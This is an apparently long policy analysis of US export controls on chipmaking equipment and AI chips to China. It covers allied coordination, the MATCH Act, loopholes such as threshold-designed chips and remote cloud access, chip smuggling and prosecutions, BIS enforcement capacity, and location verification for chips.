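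Expanding the control list isn't always a mistake, though. The December 2024 expansion added high-bandwidth memory, which has since become one of the main limits on Chinese AI chips.

The Soviet Union also obtained much of the technology it wanted. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about three quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations. The Soviet Union still stayed behind. Lind and Mastanduno think this was mainly because its factories couldn't make good use of what they got. Managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment put them at risk of falling short. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three counterclockwise turns.

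Chinese companies face real competition and have built world-leading industries in solar panels and batteries, partly with foreign technology. Leaked technology would therefore help China more than it helped the Soviet Union.

America's partners had stronger reasons to cooperate during the Cold War. Soviet forces directly threatened most of them, while the Netherlands and Germany face no such threat from China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of the allies' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once. The United States now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies can stock up between one country's announcement and the next.

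Even when conditions were better, threats against allies could backfire. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop work in Europe on a Soviet gas pipeline by applying American controls to the European subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign goods made with American technology. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the administration dropped the sanctions within months.

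Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the United States should keep its lists short and avoid creating a new CoCom. They warn that a formal body would make governments choose sides, and that countries such as South Korea might stay out. But Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, and Emily Weinstein have proposed such a body for the main democracies with advanced technology. It would give members common rules and shorten the gaps between their announcements.

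### Delay as the aim

Defenders of CoCom can accept most of this history, because they think its purpose was to make Soviet progress slower and more expensive, not to stop the Soviet Union from ever getting a technology. Someone who smuggles a machine pays more for it, waits longer, and has to run it without the maker's help.

Some evidence supports this view. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later.

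Mountain's estimate of the lead for 1978 is far shorter than the Pentagon's for a few years earlier, though the two may cover different products. Both estimates also came from people with a stake in the controls, so they are weak evidence of how much delay CoCom achieved. The record is also biased in the other direction, because investigators write reports about breaches but nobody reports the sales that companies decided not to attempt.

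If delay is the aim, the breaches that Lind and Mastanduno describe do not prove that CoCom failed. But delay helps only while the leader keeps advancing, and the allies must share the burden every year. Delay is therefore a better argument for controls on a fast-moving technology such as AI chips than on machine tools that change little in a decade.

### Why Wassenaar is slower still

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members must all agree before they can change their common list. This requirement slowed BIS's work on emerging technologies, and it gives Russia, a member, a veto. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list as its relations with the West have worsened, and has used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

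Putting an item on the list doesn't keep it out of China either. Members must control listed items, but each decides which sales to approve. If one member refuses to sell a sensitive item, another may make the sale and tell the others afterwards. Under CoCom, the first country could have blocked the sale.

Wassenaar also isn't aimed at any particular country. Most of its founders were worried about countries such as Iran and North Korea, and companies from many member countries do a lot of business in China. The most advanced lithography machines are on the Wassenaar list, but the arrangement doesn't require members to block their sale to Chinese companies. Governments that want to deny technology to China have therefore negotiated in smaller groups, as they did over quantum computers in 2024.

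### Who makes the machines that make chips

Chipmaking equipment is a favourable case for a small group because companies in three countries make most of the advanced machines.

| Step | What the machine does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Applies and develops the light-sensitive film | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
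| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the material | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Adds thin layers of material | Applied Materials and Lam Research; Tokyo Electron; ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Cleaning | Removes particles and chemicals | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures features | KLA (US); Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) |

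If the United States refuses to sell etching or deposition machines, the buyer may order them from Tokyo Electron instead. Lithography machines have fewer suppliers. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a very short wavelength and can print the finest features. ASML also dominates the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that shines light with a longer wavelength through a film of water, and its only competitor in that market is Nikon.

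No American company makes either type, so the United States can't deny them by restricting its own exporters. Washington has some leverage, however, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego.

### How the allies joined

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. The Biden administration wanted broader restrictions. After restricting exports of American chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it reached an unpublished understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 categories of equipment that July, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. In September, the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

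A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with an implicit threat of American extraterritorial controls. The threat in the payoff table is therefore a fair description of what happened, although the Dutch government may also have had its own security concerns.

The allies' rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese factories used the time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Some of the increase came from old orders that ASML could fill because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs.

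In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over two older ASML immersion models headed to advanced Chinese factories, even if they contained only a trace of American content. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024. When BIS extended its reach over foreign chipmaking equipment again that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had similar controls. The exemption was a kind of side payment, since it let the two governments keep deciding on their companies' exports in return for keeping their controls close to those of the US.

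### Older machines and repairs

The three countries' rules still differ. BIS restricts sales to named companies and to factories that make advanced chips, and its foreign direct product rule lets it restrict foreign goods made with American technology. None of America's partners has a similar rule. The Dutch and Japanese governments mainly license particular types of equipment, and Japan's rule doesn't mention China.

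Immersion machines below the Dutch limits can still help make advanced chips. A factory can print a fine pattern by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but SMIC has used it to make chips for Huawei that would otherwise have required EUV.

Repairs are a larger gap. The United States bars American toolmakers from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Their engineers work full-time inside the factories, calibrating machines and replacing worn parts. In 2025 the Trump administration asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict this work.

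Some experts think that China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without this servicing. ChinaTalk doubts it because most of the engineers are local Chinese people whom the factories could hire directly. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and they come mainly from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes, but ChinaTalk found that nobody really knows how well they would work. Unlike an export ban, a servicing ban would affect machines that China already owns, so it could matter more than new limits on sales.

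### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence bill of December 2026, is an attempt by Congress to close these gaps. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), set out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

- The Commerce and State departments begin talks with the supplier countries immediately, and have 60 days to list the machines and Chinese factories to be covered.
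- By day 90, they tell Congress how the talks are going and which incentives might persuade the allies.
- By day 150, they either certify that every supplier country has adopted matching controls or name those that haven't.
- Without that certification, they must apply American controls to the named countries' machines and parts, and refuse permission to service machines in the listed factories.

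The departments could extend the deadline only once, by up to 90 days, and only if an ally was already taking concrete steps. If an ally adopted the controls later, Washington could lift its own controls on that country's exports. The law would expire after five years.

American officials could claim authority over a foreign machine if they found any American content in it, or a chip presumably made with American technology. In practice, that covers almost any modern machine.

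The original text also included a test of foreign availability. The text covered equipment that no country of concern, such as China or Russia, could make in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. Officials could exclude equipment that Chinese companies could already make at that volume and standard, except for immersion DUV machines, all of which the text covered.

The timetable is meant to make the threat credible. An ally might expect a president to back down, but it would have less reason to if the law left him no choice. Enforcement is the weak point, because if ASML kept servicing Chinese machines, the most severe response would be to cut it off from American parts, which would also stop it from supplying chipmakers such as Intel and TSMC. ChinaTalk expects this administration to find some leeway in how strictly it enforces the law.

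Reuters reported in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* that sponsors removed some restrictions within two weeks of introducing the bill, after allies and American technology companies objected. They kept the ban on selling immersion machines anywhere in China. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) cite the former official Chris McGuire, who says that even the weaker December version would ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy.

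### The objections and the sponsors' answer

The Dutch government objects mainly to the extension of American law to Dutch exports. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks are quoted in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, which has an interest in publicising disputes between the allies.

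Lost sales are another obstacle. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The original bill offered no compensation, though it asked officials to assess incentives. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate version gave incentives more weight, but neither version set an amount.

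The sponsors answer that cooperation has been given enough time, since Washington has been negotiating with both governments since the Biden administration. They also appeal to fairness, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have given up business in China that their foreign competitors kept. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes the aim as stopping adversaries from buying critical machines that they can't build themselves, whether from America or its partners. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, points out that factories in China under American or allied control could keep operating under it.

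ChinaTalk adds that the 1982 pipeline dispute may be a poor guide to the MATCH Act. Reagan consulted little before acting, and European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of a few companies. But one of them is the most valuable company in the Netherlands, so a Dutch government is unlikely to see that company's income as a purely private matter.

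ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster. ASML would lose money under the bill, but his argument is somewhat convincing for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. It is weaker for lithography, where they are much further behind. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China couldn't make its own chips without these foreign tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years. His claim is too broad for the whole range of equipment but more plausible for lithography, where the bill's sponsors refused to make concessions.

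China also objects to the bill, and it can threaten the ally too. In the earlier example, with an American penalty of 3, refusing was worth 6 to the ally and selling was worth 5. If China then threatens the ally with a loss of 2 for refusing, refusing is worth only 4, and the ally sells again. In April 2026 the Chinese government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against what it considers unlawful extraterritorial controls.

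The Dutch have already experienced this kind of pressure. In autumn 2025, their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

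## Why do controls leak, and what does enforcement take?

Even if every supplier country refuses to sell a type of chip to China, chips sold legally elsewhere can still end up there or serve Chinese customers from abroad. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have obtained advanced American computing power by buying chips that Nvidia redesigned to fall under the limits, buying through subsidiaries in other countries, renting chips abroad, and smuggling them. Smuggling was a crime from the start, but much of the rest was legal until BIS changed its rules.

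| Gap in the controls | Opened | BIS's answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chips with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | New thresholds, October 2023 | 12 months |
| Chips with less processing power but fast memory (H20) | October 2023 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 18 months |
| Purchases by subsidiaries abroad | October 2022 | Licence requirement, November 2023 | 13 months |
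| Doubt about whether that requirement still applied | May 2025 | Guidance, May 2026 | 12 months |
| Rented computing in third countries | October 2022 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 49 months |

### Designing to the threshold

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power much like TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 with the same processing power but links slowed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

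Nvidia broke no rule by doing this. Companies can design chips to stay within a published numerical limit. A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its processor, its memory and its links to other chips. If BIS limits only some of these, a designer will cut whichever one matters least to customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to make up for the slow links.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its link-speed test for chips in October 2023 and relied on total processing performance and on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then cut processing power in the H20 but kept full-speed links and fast memory. The H20 runs finished models well, and that became more valuable as developers built models that reason at length before answering.

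In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies against redesigning chips to fall just within export limits. "I'm going to control it the very next day," she said. Nvidia's H20, one such chip, stayed on sale for another 16 months, until the next administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting it and other chips with similar memory or link speeds.

Limiting more features would make redesign harder, but it would also catch more chips meant for games and ordinary servers. BIS could instead ban any chip that is "useful for advanced AI", but exporters would then have to ask BIS about every product. A threshold is meant to prompt some redesign. BIS wanted China to have weaker chips, and the H20 was much weaker for training. The threshold failed more clearly with the H800, because its buyers gave up so little performance.

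### Subsidiaries and a year of doubt

The first chip controls depended mainly on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could buy one through a subsidiary in another country. BIS closed that gap on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whatever the destination.

BIS then made its own requirement unclear. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later it said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. An exporter selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia now had to decide whether the older requirement still applied after being moved into that rule.

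BIS didn't settle the question until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. A spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) described the guidance as a clarification of requirements "in place since 2023".

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that there may have been an 18-month enforcement gap, and that Trump officials disputed whether one had existed. By BIS's dates, the uncertainty lasted just under 13 months. Both positions are reasonable, because the requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, but a cautious lawyer could have read BIS's announcement as suspending it. There is no public count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during that period.

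The guidance did little about chips already delivered. BIS told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing theirs until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. They also describe a GAO decision of 12 May 2026 that added to the confusion. GAO found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, so the decision probably changed little in practice.

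Subsidiaries of Entity List companies still need a licence to buy advanced AI chips while the affiliates rule is suspended, because the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries also covers them.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own. It can rent time in a foreign data centre, send its data over the internet and download the finished model, without any hardware entering China.

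BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley. The position made sense when companies mostly rented computers for email and databases. After October 2022, the same position meant that a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it was barred from importing.

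Officials knew about the gap early, and BIS asked for comments on cloud computing when it revised the chip rules in 2023. The House later passed Representative Mike Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026), but the Senate did not take it up. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that a small group in the administration was working on a rule by August 2026. Nvidia acted a little sooner than the government. By early November it was telling its cloud partners that 51% of their business must be non-Chinese (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026).

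The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls the chip rather than the rental. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. BIS set the threshold for "significant" at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

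Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the control hard to sidestep:

- The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator can't stay under it by spreading one large cluster over several buildings.
- The control covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before it gives Chinese ones access above the limit.
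- Putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not take them out of the rule, however small their share of the server's value.

The rule newly requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts sales to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company, provided the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

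| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit must have a licence or cut them off |

### What a cluster at the limit can do

An operator could rent up to 757 H200 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832, to Chinese customers and stay below the limit. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips.

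DeepSeek's V3 was among the best open-weight models in the world when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that its full training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. A cluster of 757 chips could therefore repeat the training in about 153 days.

Two years later, a model of that size is far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H200s would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day and take more than 50 years to reach that total.

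BIS has therefore set the limit low enough to keep Chinese developers from training a frontier model on one foreign cluster. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this purpose from the rule. But 757 chips are still enough to adapt an existing model, run experiments or serve many users. A company could also rent below the limit from several unconnected operators. Chips spread out this way would be of little use for one big training run, in which all the chips must exchange data constantly, but they would work well for answering queries, which different sites can handle separately.

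### What the industry objects to

Morrison Foerster advises clients to consider challenging the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. Cloud companies connect their data centres to keep services running when one fails, so an operator with a few Chinese customers in each of several cities may exceed the threshold without having built anything like a supercomputer. It might have to separate its Chinese customers from the rest, which would cost money and make the whole network less efficient.

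The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". In them, BIS took a position on the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed. Operators had relied on the bureau's published view that such access was not an export, so they have a strong complaint if officials now treat their earlier conduct as a violation.

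The timetable is also tight. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, before any surge in data centre applications. BIS also issued the rule without asking for comments first, and companies might have caught some of the drafting problems. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

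The rule quickly disrupted the AI cloud business. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of that business will probably resume once operators have licences or other customers. Chinese developers may move training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models, which would make them more dependent on licensed, domestic and smuggled chips at home.

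### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody has a reliable count, and the published estimates measure different things.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. Its sources were sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. That sum would buy around 16,000 chips at the price it found for an eight-chip B200 server, about $489,000. The $1 billion is a minimum because it covers only sales that reporters could document.

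In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They started from reported smuggling operations and added an allowance for undetected ones. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on that allowance.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports the largest figure, citing SemiAnalysis data that show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. A server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 1.8 per B200, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million H100s or 830,000 B200s, and fewer if the figure includes cooling. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry and is well placed to follow shipments, but its figure is a running total and can't be compared directly with an estimate for a single year.

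CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone is slightly more than the 130,000 H200s that Nvidia could have sold there under licence by October 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggled chips outnumber licensed H200s by at least six to one, and they would help explain why Chinese models trail American ones by less than expected from the gap in computing power. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

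The chips remain expensive despite smuggling. The Financial Times found B200 servers selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States, and Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of newer B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. High prices suggest supply is short, though strong demand would also raise them.

### Prosecutions

The main criminal cases have grown in size.

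| Date | Place | Case |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that went to Malaysia |
| August 2025 | California | US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping H100s and other chips through Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025 | Florida | Prosecutors charged four people over 400 A100s sent to China and later shipments that agents stopped |
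| December 2025 | Texas | Prosecutors announced guilty pleas by a company and its owner over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly so |
| March 2026 | New York | Prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers |
| December 2026 | United States | Prosecutors unsealed an indictment of an executive who allegedly worked with Megaspeed |

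The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The defendants had smuggled the same chip. Their sales were still crimes, since a licence lets officials choose the buyer and attach conditions, but the timing made it harder for prosecutors to argue that every such chip was a grave danger.

In the New York case, prosecutors allege that after the real servers had left, the defendants set out non-working replicas for inspectors to count. If so, even an in-person inspection may not show where the chips are.

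The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its former executive Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, according to Johnson. ABC News gives the government's account of the inquiry, which the Commerce Department opened in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites and interviewed Huang alongside Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia.

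On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that they accuse Shao of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) adds that Shao allegedly did so on Megaspeed's behalf. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times.

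Prosecution can deter future smuggling, but it seldom undoes a shipment already made. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the indictment, and a chip does much of its most valuable work in that time. American courts also have no practical way to recover a chip from a Chinese data centre.

### Does smuggling pay?

Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the punishment. Suppose a dealer buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million, the mark-up the Financial Times found, for a gain of $50 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which here would be $300 million. For a dealer who cares only about money, the deal is profitable on average if the chance of a full penalty is below one in six.

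A bill described by FDD Action would raise the maximum penalty to four times the transaction's value, which would cut the break-even chance to one in twelve. Another bill would offer whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in cases above $1 million. An informant could then earn at least $30 million from a $300 million fine, which might well tempt one of the many people needed to move a warehouse full of servers. A third bill would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case.

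These sums depend on BIS being able to collect penalties. A shell company abroad may have no assets by the time officials find it, and the people behind it may never enter a country that would extradite them. The prospect of prison, for up to 20 years per violation, probably worries an American executive far more than a dealer in Shenzhen. The main effect of larger penalties is therefore to make manufacturers and distributors more careful about whom they supply.

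### A small agency and a very large trade

BIS has few people to enforce the controls. Its staff of fewer than 600 also write the rules, process some 30,000 licence applications a year and cover every other dual-use item, from machine tools to toxins. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than the roughly $300 million the administration had requested.

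American companies export more than $2 trillion of goods a year, so BIS has about ten cents to oversee each $1,000 of trade, though this somewhat understates its resources because most of those goods need no licence. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and at that rate it takes in the bureau's annual budget in less than five hours. The servers in the New York case were worth more than ten times that budget.

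The shortage is most obvious abroad. BIS has stationed only about a dozen export control officers in other countries. In early 2025, a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the alleged smuggling ran. With help from other officials, the bureau completed about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2023, or one for every 25 licence applications it handled that year. The bureau can't inspect a site without the host government's cooperation, and in China it has often waited months for permission.

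FDD Action lists bills in Congress that go beyond funding. They would post more officers at embassies, let BIS pay competitive salaries to chip engineers, and modernise the computer systems it uses to spot shell companies. More inspectors would help most if they knew where to look. AI chips are easier to find than most goods because a few companies make them, each chip has a serial number, and a cluster large enough to justify smuggling needs a building with a great deal of electricity.

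### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the December 2026 defence bill, would require the Commerce Department to establish "chip security mechanisms" for advanced chips sold abroad, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Act's supporters most often discuss location verification, which would use the chips themselves to help locate them.

Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, and a false signal can fool it. The usual proposal, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), relies on the speed of light instead. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. If the reply takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's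 distance *d* from the server must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower and rarely in a straight line, so the true distance is usually much less.

Timing a chip's replies to a server in Singapore could help check whether the chip is still in the data centre in southern Malaysia for which it was licensed. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, too far for a signal to travel there and back within 10 milliseconds. If the chip replies within that time, it can't be in mainland China or Hainan. It could still be in Indonesia or Thailand, but timing its replies to servers in other cities would narrow the area.

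An owner can't make a chip look closer than it is, because nothing can speed up the signal. The owner can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away and raises suspicion. So the test can prove that a chip is near where it should be, but not that it is in China. A slow reply may just mean a congested network, and no reply may mean that the chip has broken or that its owner keeps it offline for good security reasons.

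The test is also less useful close to China. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from the border, so a chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond to prove that it was still in Vietnam. Ordinary network equipment alone can add that much delay.

If American companies had 500,000 chips to track abroad and 1% missed a monthly check for innocent reasons, BIS would have a dozen officers to investigate 5,000 unexplained absences a month. The pattern of absences would help them decide where to look. Scattered failures are probably breakdowns, but 2,000 chips that stop reporting from one site in the same week would justify a visit.

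#### Trust and tampering

The most serious technical objection is that someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer location checks from a computer in Malaysia while the chip worked in China. A smuggler who has the chip can take as long as the attack requires, and engineers have broken many supposedly secure chips before. But if every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat a delicate attack thousands of times, unless a software flaw exposes all the keys at once. Nvidia's recent data centre chips already contain such keys for other security purposes, so a software update might be enough to add location checks to them, but older chips would stay outside the system.

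Customers' distrust may be a harder problem. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against building "kill switches" and back doors into its chips, saying that hackers and hostile governments would find them too. A location check is much less intrusive, because it needs to reveal only a reply time, not what the chip is computing, and gives no one the power to turn the chip off. But a foreign buyer has to trust that the check does no more than this, and may reasonably worry that a later American government will demand more through the same channel. Publishing the software for outsiders to inspect and letting an independent body run the servers would address part of that concern.

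Nvidia has since weakened its own case somewhat by announcing, in December 2025, optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. The software helps honest operators find stolen equipment, but smugglers will not install it. To catch them, the Commerce Department would have to make location checks a condition of export.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A cluster in Malaysia could pass every check while a Chinese developer trained a model on it from Beijing. To enforce the November 2026 limit, BIS will depend on data centre operators to identify their customers' ultimate owners and report them honestly, even though the operators earn revenue from those customers.

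## How far does feasible policy fall short of its stated goals?

Even if BIS could find every exported chip and identify every user, officials would still disagree about what the controls are for. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Yet the chip measures he had approved for the defence bill still let China buy the H200.

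### Five goals since 2022

On 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the broadest goal, which was for the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Until then, the country had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Sullivan called this approach a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited advanced chips.

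On 27 April 2023, Sullivan gave a narrower account in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, describing "a small yard and high fence" around technology that could tilt the military balance (Sullivan, 2023).

The Trump administration added the goal of worldwide use of American AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 states that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", as quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the idea to China that month. Quartz reported that he wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips.

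In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave its H200 rule the more modest aim of keeping China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. On 3 February Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he wanted "no Chinese military end-users" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026)).

Some of these goals conflict. Almost any technology adds something to a country's lead, so officials who want the largest possible lead have no reason to stop adding controls, but keeping a small yard requires them to stop. Sullivan could reply that a few goods matter far more than the rest, since in 2022 he called computing technologies "force multipliers" for other fields. But controlling those few goods also slows all the other fields.

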